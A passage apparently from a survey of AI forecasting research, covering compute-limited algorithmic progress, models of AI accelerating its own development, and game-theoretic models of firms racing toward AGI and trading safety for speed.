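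The size of the economy sets a looser limit. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if this investment more than doubles annually. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $8 trillion in 2030, around 7 percent of current world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically. Otherwise compute would grow more slowly, though even flat spending would add chips every year. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. In the worked example at the start, that would lengthen the wait from 2.8 years to between 8 and 11.

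The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. If power or factories come to limit the whole industry, competition among developers will mostly raise prices further, and a truce would delay AGI by less than it would have in 2026.

### How well the assumptions hold up

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and capability on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95 percent after adjusting for how well each model's training compute was divided between model size and data. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Accounting for this raised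 the forecast delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven, so the main forecasts understate the delays if returns to compute are diminishing.

That test holds algorithms fixed, so it is no evidence for the equation that makes algorithmic progress depend on experiments, and all the larger delays come from that equation. The support for it is mostly that compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. They would have grown just as steadily if algorithms had improved at a constant rate regardless of compute. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some methods help more at larger scale is an independent reason to expect a connection between compute and algorithmic progress, but it doesn't establish that the two are proportional.

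The equation also leaves out researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour, give it two-thirds of the weight in research, and assume OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. The result changes little because training runs still grow more slowly and staff numbers grow much more slowly than chips. It could change a great deal if AI systems did the research, since their numbers could grow far faster than any company's staff.

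Researchers have not settled whether more labour can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on AI companies using two versions of a model. Labour substitutes easily for compute in the basic version, but hardly at all in the version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe their data on research compute and wages as limited.

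Leaving out labour also rules out self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own contributions keep speeding up AI progress. A complete freeze on compute shows how strong this assumption is. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, it would rise 59,000-fold in ten years. With experiment compute frozen at its current level, the equation gives a rise of only about 8-fold if λ is 1, or 27-fold if λ is 0.5. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model stops being accurate if software-driven acceleration begins.

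Time horizons have already grown faster than the model predicts. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, reports that they have doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, or roughly tenfold a year, without faster growth in compute costs. Under the model, they should have kept growing at the old rate of about 3.3-fold a year. The post suggests that developers got a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, which at first used so little compute that they could expand it very quickly. If so, growth should return to the old rate once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, which the post forecast for 2026 or 2027.

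It is hard to check whether that has happened. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised its test in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

The dates in the forecast look too late. If the best models had a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, tenfold growth would take them to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, by May 2027. Even at the old rate, they would reach 160 hours in spring 2028, before most of the expected slowdown in compute. The proportional link between compute and progress could still hold from that higher starting point.

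A real slowdown would be the best test of the model. The model would be wrong if compute growth halved for three or four years, well beyond the lag, while algorithmic efficiency kept improving at its old rate. Researchers would have to measure the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, because smaller training runs would hold back the newest models' scores even if algorithms were unaffected. Comparing companies is a weaker test because they learn from each other. If Anthropic and OpenAI each relied only on its own experiments, Anthropic's effective compute should grow about a fifth faster on a logarithmic scale, given the growth in compute spending that Epoch AI reports for the two companies. A developer could test the model sooner by holding some research teams' chips constant for a year or two while other teams' supply grew, and comparing how much each group improved training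 efficiency.

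## Growth models: when AI speeds up its own development

AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI, so a better system can help researchers build the next one. Growth models that leave out this feedback may underestimate how fast algorithms will improve. Economists have added it to their models to find out whether it could keep AI progress speeding up without more researchers or chips. Current estimates are so close to the threshold for sustained acceleration that small changes in the data reverse the answer.

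### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop with two main steps. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, even on the same chips. More capable models then add to the research effort, alongside human researchers and experiments, and the extra effort produces still better algorithms.

The acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. In the model, this happens when the product of three elasticities is greater than one:

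return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the eventual percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from a 1 percent rise in research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The response of research to capability is the percentage rise in research effort when models become 1 percent more capable. The response of capability to algorithms is the percentage rise in model capability from a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency.

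If the product of the elasticities is 0.5, a discovery that raises algorithmic efficiency by 1 percent produces better models, and their extra research eventually adds another 0.5 percent. That gain leads to a further 0.25 percent, and the gains keep shrinking as the total approaches 2 percent, double the effect of the discovery alone. If the product is 1.2, each round adds more than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until something lowers one of the elasticities.

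Full automation of AI research would therefore not guarantee acceleration. Ideas could become harder to find faster than the automated research effort grew.

### The calibration

When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold annual growth for both, which gives a return of 1.

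They measure capability with the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Across past models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute. One more ECI point then takes about 15 percent more effective compute, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. With a return of 1, finding 15 percent better algorithms takes about 15 percent more research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

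Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff thought that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The product of the three elasticities is therefore 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

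A loop of that strength would still more than double the effect of research effort from outside the loop, including effort that a company adds to beat its rivals. An extra 1 percent of such effort would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 percent, instead of 1 percent.

The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 research employees, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the true gain was probably somewhat lower. Research effort also includes experiments, so if researchers account for a third of research costs, quadrupling their output raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

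The 15 percent threshold may be too high as well. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as one of the broader estimates suggests, while research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is log 6 / log 3, or about 1.6. The threshold then falls to 9.4 percent, just above the 9 percent estimate. If efficiency grows tenfold, as rumoured, the threshold would be 7.3 percent, which is below the estimate, so the loop would already be self-sustaining.

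### Why the 9 percent is probably rising

The 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have added much more than the earliest. Cunningham and colleagues argue that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because early models could do almost none of the work. As a hypothetical example, if output doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent, but the gain over the last four would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

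OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies would be unlikely to shift compute to these models so quickly unless the models had become much more useful for research. But OpenAI did not say how large the share had become, so it may still be small.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate how strongly research responds to capability: multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of a capability point relative to running more copies. Older data suggest that one point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies. Even at 30 percent, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 percent threshold. If a point is worth only 15 percent more copies, the whole budget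 would not quite be enough. This is a reason to doubt that companies have already crossed the threshold, although the data date from 2023.

### Better AI researchers and more of them

Most growth models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (how much research AI does per chip on those tasks).

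Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to quickly become both more efficient and able to do more tasks. If AI still cannot do some essential tasks, the humans who do them limit the pace of progress, however efficient AI becomes. Without efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work as AI takes on more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and one for capability, and both have to exceed one. He estimates 1.07 for efficiency, because the work AI gets from each chip has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. He estimates 3.45 for capability, using METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. On his assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only humans could do before.

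When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published estimates, both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of simulations, though he warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations, and lowering its central estimate by about 6 percent would stop the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration falls short because AI adds too little to research per point of capability. In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over tasks easily fast enough but may not become cheap enough to run.

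### Can compute replace researchers?

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, which could be the tightest constraint. AI researchers may produce thousands of promising ideas a day, but testing them requires chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, gives two conflicting estimates of how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. That gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above one means a company can easily replace one input with the other. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute,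 the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

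Whether a software-driven acceleration can last depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute. If they are good substitutes, a growing population of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress by designing better experiments and choosing them more carefully. If they are poor substitutes, compute limits research effort, and progress could accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

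The maximum speedup could still be large. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a formula in which compute and researchers are moderately poor substitutes. Under that formula, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Developers would make a year's progress in 12 days, at least until ideas became harder to find.

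One objection to such formulas is that the ratio of researchers to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this objection compelling against the simple formula, but weaker if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps if small experiments are informative, but not if each test has to be a fixed fraction of the largest training run, because the number of such tests depends only on how the company divides its chips.

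Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, conclude that better evidence will have to come mainly from experiments. A company could ration some teams' chips or randomly vary the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version of the second experiment that uses AI labour in place of extra staff. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

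### Labour and data

Human labour could also slow the loop if AI remains poor at some parts of research, such as choosing which problems to work on. METR tested how far AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. This suggests that current agents quickly run out of easy ideas, at least on that task.

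Even excellent AI researchers would get in one another's way. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. A training run takes time no matter how many others run in parallel, and a million researchers need some way to avoid repeating one another's work. Better tools for dividing and coordinating research can let more researchers work usefully at once. If those tools improve as fast as the population of AI researchers grows, the usual result still holds. If they improve more slowly, progress accelerates more slowly or settles at a higher but steady rate.

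Data may be another constraint. Developers can filter poor text out of their training data only once, but they can keep creating practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI may help to design them. Tasks are easiest to create when a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely to accelerate in these narrow capabilities in the near term than in the broad capabilities most jobs require. So AI could get much better at optimising algorithms without AGI arriving correspondingly sooner.

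Some gains also have limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If the best new algorithms work well only in very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, further discoveries would eventually require more training compute.

### Where these models came from

The compute-centred version of these models goes back to Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. An earlier forecasting model, Bio Anchors, assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve at steady exponential rates. Davidson made both rates depend on spending and on how much of the research AI could do.

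He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he considered anything from about 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In his full model, the transition took about 12 years with growing human investment but no help from AI. Adding AI's contribution to research and to the economy cut this to about five years, and the median fell to three once he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs.

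The model's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors. AI has progressed so fast that both dates now look much too late. The reasons for the difference remain relevant: higher spending, help from AI in research, and the large stock of chips available to run many copies of a model. Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, also concludes that AGI of a given difficulty arrives sooner if AI becomes useful for research well before it can do everything, because AI then has longer to help.

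Davidson let chips and software improve and spending grow at the same time. Later models often hold chips fixed to test whether software alone could sustain an acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds them fixed for the period after AI has automated AI research, and the number of automated researchers rises as software improves. Tadepalli dropped the assumption that many weak researchers can replace a strong one, and Trammell dropped the assumption that any number of them can work at once. Cunningham and colleagues added data, which Davidson had left out, and rewrote the condition for sustained acceleration in terms of quantities that companies could measure now.

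### How better models pay for more chips

Holding chips fixed is useful for studying software, but companies buy more chips when their models improve. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the software loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning unlimited growth in finite time, within six years.

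The economic loop also works inside a single company. A better model attracts customers and investors, and their money buys chips for training, experiments and AI researchers, which help produce a better model. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for the two loops together but do not calibrate it. Their other figures allow a rough calibration. If the software loop has a strength of 0.59, compute makes up two-thirds of research costs, and a company's chips grow in line with its budget, the combined loops reach the threshold when each extra ECI point raises the budget by about 4 percent.

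AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If the best models gain 15 points a year, revenue grows by more than 7 percent per point, well above the required 4 percent. This estimate probably exaggerates the loop's strength, because revenue would have grown somewhat anyway as customers learned to use existing models. It also assumes that companies can always buy more chips without driving up the price. Still, the economic loop may currently add more to acceleration than AI's own research does, though it would weaken once the leading developers used most of the world's compute.

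However, investors' expectations largely determine AI companies' budgets, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Revenue is not the main source of funding. Investors can therefore pay for chips years before a model earns enough to cover their cost. They can also stop paying because they expect less from the technology, even if nothing has gone wrong with it yet.

Competition affects the loop through investors' expectations. An investor in an AI company has to judge both whether AI will be profitable and whether the company will stay ahead of its rivals. A company's strong release can make it easier for that company to raise money and harder for a rival. It may also increase total investment if the rival's backers decide their company has to spend more to catch up.

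### What the loop means for rivals

None of these growth models includes rival companies, so their implications for competition are mostly inference. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the leader has about 3.5 times as much as the follower. If the loop raises growth to 144-fold a year, the leader has 12 times as much. If growth slows to 3.5-fold a year, the leader has less than twice as much. A strong loop can therefore widen the gap in capability even if the follower stays six months behind.

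The follower's lag, measured in time, may well grow too if customers and investors move to the leader and their money buys it more chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between AI companies could turn into large differences in capability and power. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. He and others apply the same argument to countries.

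Copying limits how far the leader can pull ahead. Followers can reach an existing level of capability with much less compute than the leader first used, and if the leader sells access to its best model, they can use it in their own research. If AI speeds up its own development only slightly, followers would probably catch up whenever the leader's progress slowed. With a strong feedback loop, a ten-month delay puts them further behind, because a leader that has tripled its pace makes 30 months of progress at the old rate in that time. The leader would also have a reason to keep its best model for internal use, even though it would give up revenue that could buy chips.

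The bottlenecks affect which companies can stay ahead. If AI researchers cannot easily make up for a shortage of experiments, a company with better algorithms cannot pull far ahead on a fixed stock of chips, and a rival with more chips may overtake it. Companies that expect this would compete harder for chips. If AI researchers can largely make up for the shortage, an early lead in software is worth more, and companies would have a stronger reason to move chips from serving customers to research.

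A strong feedback loop, in which AI greatly speeds up its own development, gives companies more reason to race, especially just before they expect the loop to become self-sustaining, when being a few months late could hurt them most. Their extra spending would bring that point closer for all of them. If the loop is weak, being first earns a company some months of higher revenue before others catch up, so letting a rival pay for the discoveries looks more attractive. But companies have to decide how much to spend before they know how strong the loop is. If they believe a small lead could become permanent, they will race even if the loop turns out to be weak.

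## Game theory: why rival firms move faster than they would together

A company that sets its own pace has to guess how its rivals will respond. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own. In most models of technology races, the equilibrium pace is faster than the one the firms would choose if they could agree. The models differ on how much faster, and a faster industry does not always reach AGI sooner.

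### Patent races

The oldest of these models are about patents. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical firms that each invest once in research. The investment determines a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. The firms' chances add up, so if one firm has a discovery rate of 10 percent a year, the expected wait is ten years, and with four such firms it is two and a half.

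When more firms join the race, each one invests less because it is less likely to win, but the first discovery still comes sooner, provided firms don't overreact to one another. Loury also found that the firms spend more than would maximise their combined profit, because each firm ignores the loss it causes the others by improving its own chance of winning.

An example with invented numbers separates the effect of having more laboratories from the effect of rivalry. Suppose the prize is worth 20, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and a firm that invests *x* makes the discovery at a yearly rate of 0.1 × √*x*. A firm with no rivals invests about 2.4 and expects to wait 6.5 years. Four rivals invest about 1.7 each, and the expected wait is 1.9 years. If those four firms chose their investments together, they would invest about 0.5 each and expect to wait 3.6 years. The expected wait is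 therefore about four and a half years shorter with four rivals than with one firm, and nearly three of those years come from having more laboratories and the rest from rivalry.

In this model, a firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than it was on its first day. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) drops that assumption. It is one of several models in which firms see how far their rivals have got and respond. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the subjects of this research include how firms that fall behind become discouraged. If a firm that falls well behind cuts its effort, a close race will tend to be faster than a lopsided one. The leading AI developers are only a few months apart, so discouragement probably isn't slowing them much.

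### Four laboratories with one laboratory's compute

In Loury's model, total spending rises with the number of firms. If the supply of chips is fixed, additional firms have to share it, and the effect on AGI's arrival date depends on how research leads to AGI.

Suppose research output rises with the square root of compute, as Gan also assumes for the pace of progress. If four laboratories each have a quarter of the compute, each produces half as much as a single laboratory with all of it would, and together they produce twice as much.

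Suppose four laboratories, each working at half the pace, replace a single laboratory that would have needed four years to reach AGI. If AGI is a chance discovery that any of them might make, the expected wait depends on their combined pace and halves to two years. If AGI requires a long accumulation of results and the laboratories share nothing, the wait depends only on the fastest one and doubles to eight years.

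Most real cases would fall somewhere between the two. Suppose AGI takes several breakthroughs in succession, each depending on chance, and every laboratory has to make all of them itself. With two breakthroughs, splitting the compute still shortens the expected wait by about 20 percent. With three it makes almost no difference, and with four it lengthens the wait by about 9 percent. Splitting becomes less favorable as the number of breakthroughs grows because one laboratory's luck is less able to make up for its slower pace.

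If the four laboratories never duplicated one another's work and each could use a third of what its rivals discovered, each would progress as fast as the single laboratory. With complete sharing, they would progress twice as fast. These results assume that output rises with the square root of compute. If it rose in direct proportion, splitting the compute among four laboratories would not change the wait for a chance discovery, but it would quadruple the wait for cumulative progress if they shared nothing.

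AI development looks more like accumulation than a lottery, because much of its past progress came from many small improvements and from larger training runs. But rivals copy one another quickly, so it is hard to say whether fragmentation has brought AGI nearer.

### Cutting safety to go faster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that, unlike a patent race, can end in disaster if teams are hasty. Each of *n* teams has a level of skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

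A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Skill decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by cutting safety when μ is small.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Once safety is below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves it. The table applies the model's formulas to the case of maximum enmity.

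| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only unskilled teams cut safety much, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

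In the model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill. When they know everyone's skill, the best team takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. But with less enmity and a small μ, making everyone's skill public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that mistaken beliefs can also be dangerous, because a developer that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. A developer that learns it is far behind, however, may give up, which lowers the risk.

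Armstrong and colleagues left time out of the model. Some team always builds the AI, and the teams' choices affect only whether it is safe. The model therefore gives no estimate of how much earlier a team would finish by skipping precautions, though skipping them would plausibly save time.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, June 2026) includes AGI's arrival date in its model. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety delay AGI but lower the chance that it causes a catastrophe.

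When the industry's resources are fixed and more firms share them, the firms put a larger proportion into speed. A simple lottery, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, helps to explain why. If a firm with one equal rival becomes 1 percent faster, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percent, because its own speed makes up half of the total. With nine equal rivals, its chance rises by about 0.9 percent. Lower safety reduces the value of winning equally in both cases, so a firm with more rivals gains more by shifting resources from safety to speed.

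Fragmentation therefore raises both total speed and the risk from AGI once it arrives. In the four-laboratory example, higher total speed means an earlier date if AGI is a chance discovery. If progress is cumulative and secret, the four laboratories would have to put four times as large a share of their compute into speed as the single laboratory does just to reach AGI by the same date.

In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, because firms put at least part of the increase into speed. The effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources make the outcome safer below a critical number of firms, where a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, and more dangerous above it, where achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A limit on each firm's compute would therefore delay AGI in either case, but below the critical number it would also make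 AGI riskier.

Firms keep racing above the critical number because staying out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe. They may as well try to win, as Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. This may be why some AI executives invest billions in AI while warning about it and asking for regulation, since a common rule would let them slow down without falling behind.

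The model gives more reason for hope about a firm that slows down alone. If it can commit convincingly to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too. A cautious public laboratory could have a similar effect. In Loury's patent race, by contrast, a firm that invests less leads its rivals to invest slightly more. Shared danger is a plausible reason for the difference, because losing to a careful rival is less frightening than losing to a reckless one. But rivals have to believe the commitment, and a company can reverse most promises to go slowly as soon as it falls behind.

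### Deploying AGI at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows how two players can be driven to deploy AGI even when both expect to lose by doing so. Tan calls the players "sovereign agents" and has the United States and China in mind, but the same reasoning can apply to firms that would suffer from the same catastrophe.

Let *V* be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys first expects

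π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the player that lets its rival deploy expects −(1 − π)*D*. The term for catastrophe is the same in both, so it disappears from the comparison. A player does better by going first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs 1, AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, safe AGI is worth 3 to the player that deploys it, and each player would lose 20 in a catastrophe. Deploying gives 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 − 1, an expected loss of 2.6. Letting the rival deploy gives an expected loss of 4. Each player therefore prefers deploying AGI to letting the other deploy it, even though both would prefer that it did not exist.

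In this example, the players race to deploy as soon as AGI is worth more than 1.25. A player with no rival would wait until it was worth 6.25, and a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until 11.25. If the value of AGI doubled every year and its safety stayed the same, two rivals would deploy 2.3 years earlier than a single player. The 2.3 years applies to when someone deploys AGI, which may differ from when a company first has it.

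If the harm from a catastrophe doubles to 40, the rivals still deploy at the same point, but a single player would wait until AGI was worth 11.25. Tan calls the range of AGI values in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

The incentive to go first also grows if each player considers itself the more careful one. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Going first then adds a benefit of 0.1 × 20 = 2. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it. A company that builds AI because it distrusts its competitors may therefore hurry more if it takes the danger more seriously.

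The argument's weakest assumption is that if one player waits, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. If the rival also waited, both would gain from further safety research, which raises π over time in Tan's own model. The result therefore applies to the last stage of a race in which neither player expects restraint from the other.

Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to deploy early. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 44 percent of AGI's value would make the rivals wait as long as the planner would. Fining the first player to deploy an extra amount if a catastrophe followed would also work, but the fine would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were global, though a smaller fine would still delay deployment somewhat.

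### When firms can respond to one another

In most of these models, firms choose once and cannot react to their rivals, but real developers can watch one another and change course. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said they would prefer a slowdown if everyone joined it, though Amodei added that an "enforceable agreement" was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites these statements and uses two models to examine when firms could slow down without such an agreement.

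*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from zero to one. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between zero and one. There is no risk of catastrophe while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the level that safety research has reached. If the leader goes beyond that level, both firms face a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

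Until then, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them at a smaller rate β. Firms that are level with safety can race at full speed or pace themselves at speed *g*, which involves no risk.

In the simplest case, the hazard is constant once the leader has passed the safety level. If α is 60 percent a year, β is 40 percent and *g* is one half, racing together instead of pacing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 10 percent a year, to the growth of both firms' profits. If the hazard is below that rate, which is about 0.8 percent a month, racing is more profitable even after allowing for the danger, and the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.

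The other cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, the growth a leading firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. It equals 30 percent a year, or 2.5 percent a month. Until the rival catches up, the leader alone determines how far capabilities are ahead of safety, so slowing down gives it a period without danger. Above this cutoff, the safe period is worth the lost growth, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

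When the rate is between 0.8 and 2.5 percent a month, the firms might race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Both would earn more if both paced, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead keeps racing against a rival that never slows down because pausing would reduce its expected profits, though only by 1.5 percent.

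A level of capability that is two years away at full speed is four years away if both firms move at half speed. But at a hazard of 20 percent a year, which is in the middle of the range, a two-year race has about a one in three chance of ending in catastrophe before the firms reach that level.

Harsher rivalry makes joint pacing easier to sustain. If β rises from 40 to 50 percent, the lower cutoff falls from 10 to 5 percent a year, because firms that race side by side cancel out more of each other's gains. The upper cutoff doesn't move, so racing remains possible wherever it was before. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs and lets firms pace safely at a higher speed.

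Joint pacing depends on who is ahead and by how much, because the leader first has to let its rival catch up. The leader will do this only if safety research is not too far behind, since otherwise it loses too much by waiting. A slowdown is therefore easier to start before capabilities have moved well beyond what safety research can handle.

These firms tolerate enormous danger because they care only about their own profits, and they tolerate more when profits grow faster. AI companies' revenue has been tripling each year, a continuous growth rate of about 110 percent. If joint progress accounted for half of that and safety research still moved at half speed, firms would pace themselves only if the hazard exceeded about 2 percent a month. The model assumes growth rates never change, which is unrealistic for such a young industry, but it suggests profit-seeking firms would keep racing at levels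 of risk most people would find unacceptable. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down sooner.

### What firms can see

A firm can break a slowdown in secret if it uses its most capable models only internally. Fudenberg and Koh model this by having each firm deploy its models, and so reveal them, only after a fixed delay. A firm that starts racing can build a lead during the delay, and keeps it when its rival finds out and races too.

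The delay in discovering cheating matters only when the hazard is between the lower and upper cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, firms won't slow down even if cheating would be discovered immediately, and above the upper one, they can sustain pacing however long discovery takes. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, firms facing a hazard of 1 percent a month can sustain pacing only if they discover cheating within about six months. At a hazard of 20 percent a year, they have almost three years. Outside evaluators with access to internal models, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

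*Racing to Ruin*, from July 2026, reaches a more complicated conclusion about openness. In its model, both firms advance at a fixed speed and choose only when to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the frontier further, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends somewhere between the point where a monopolist would stop and the later point where a firm would stop if it always wrongly believed its rival was about to stop.

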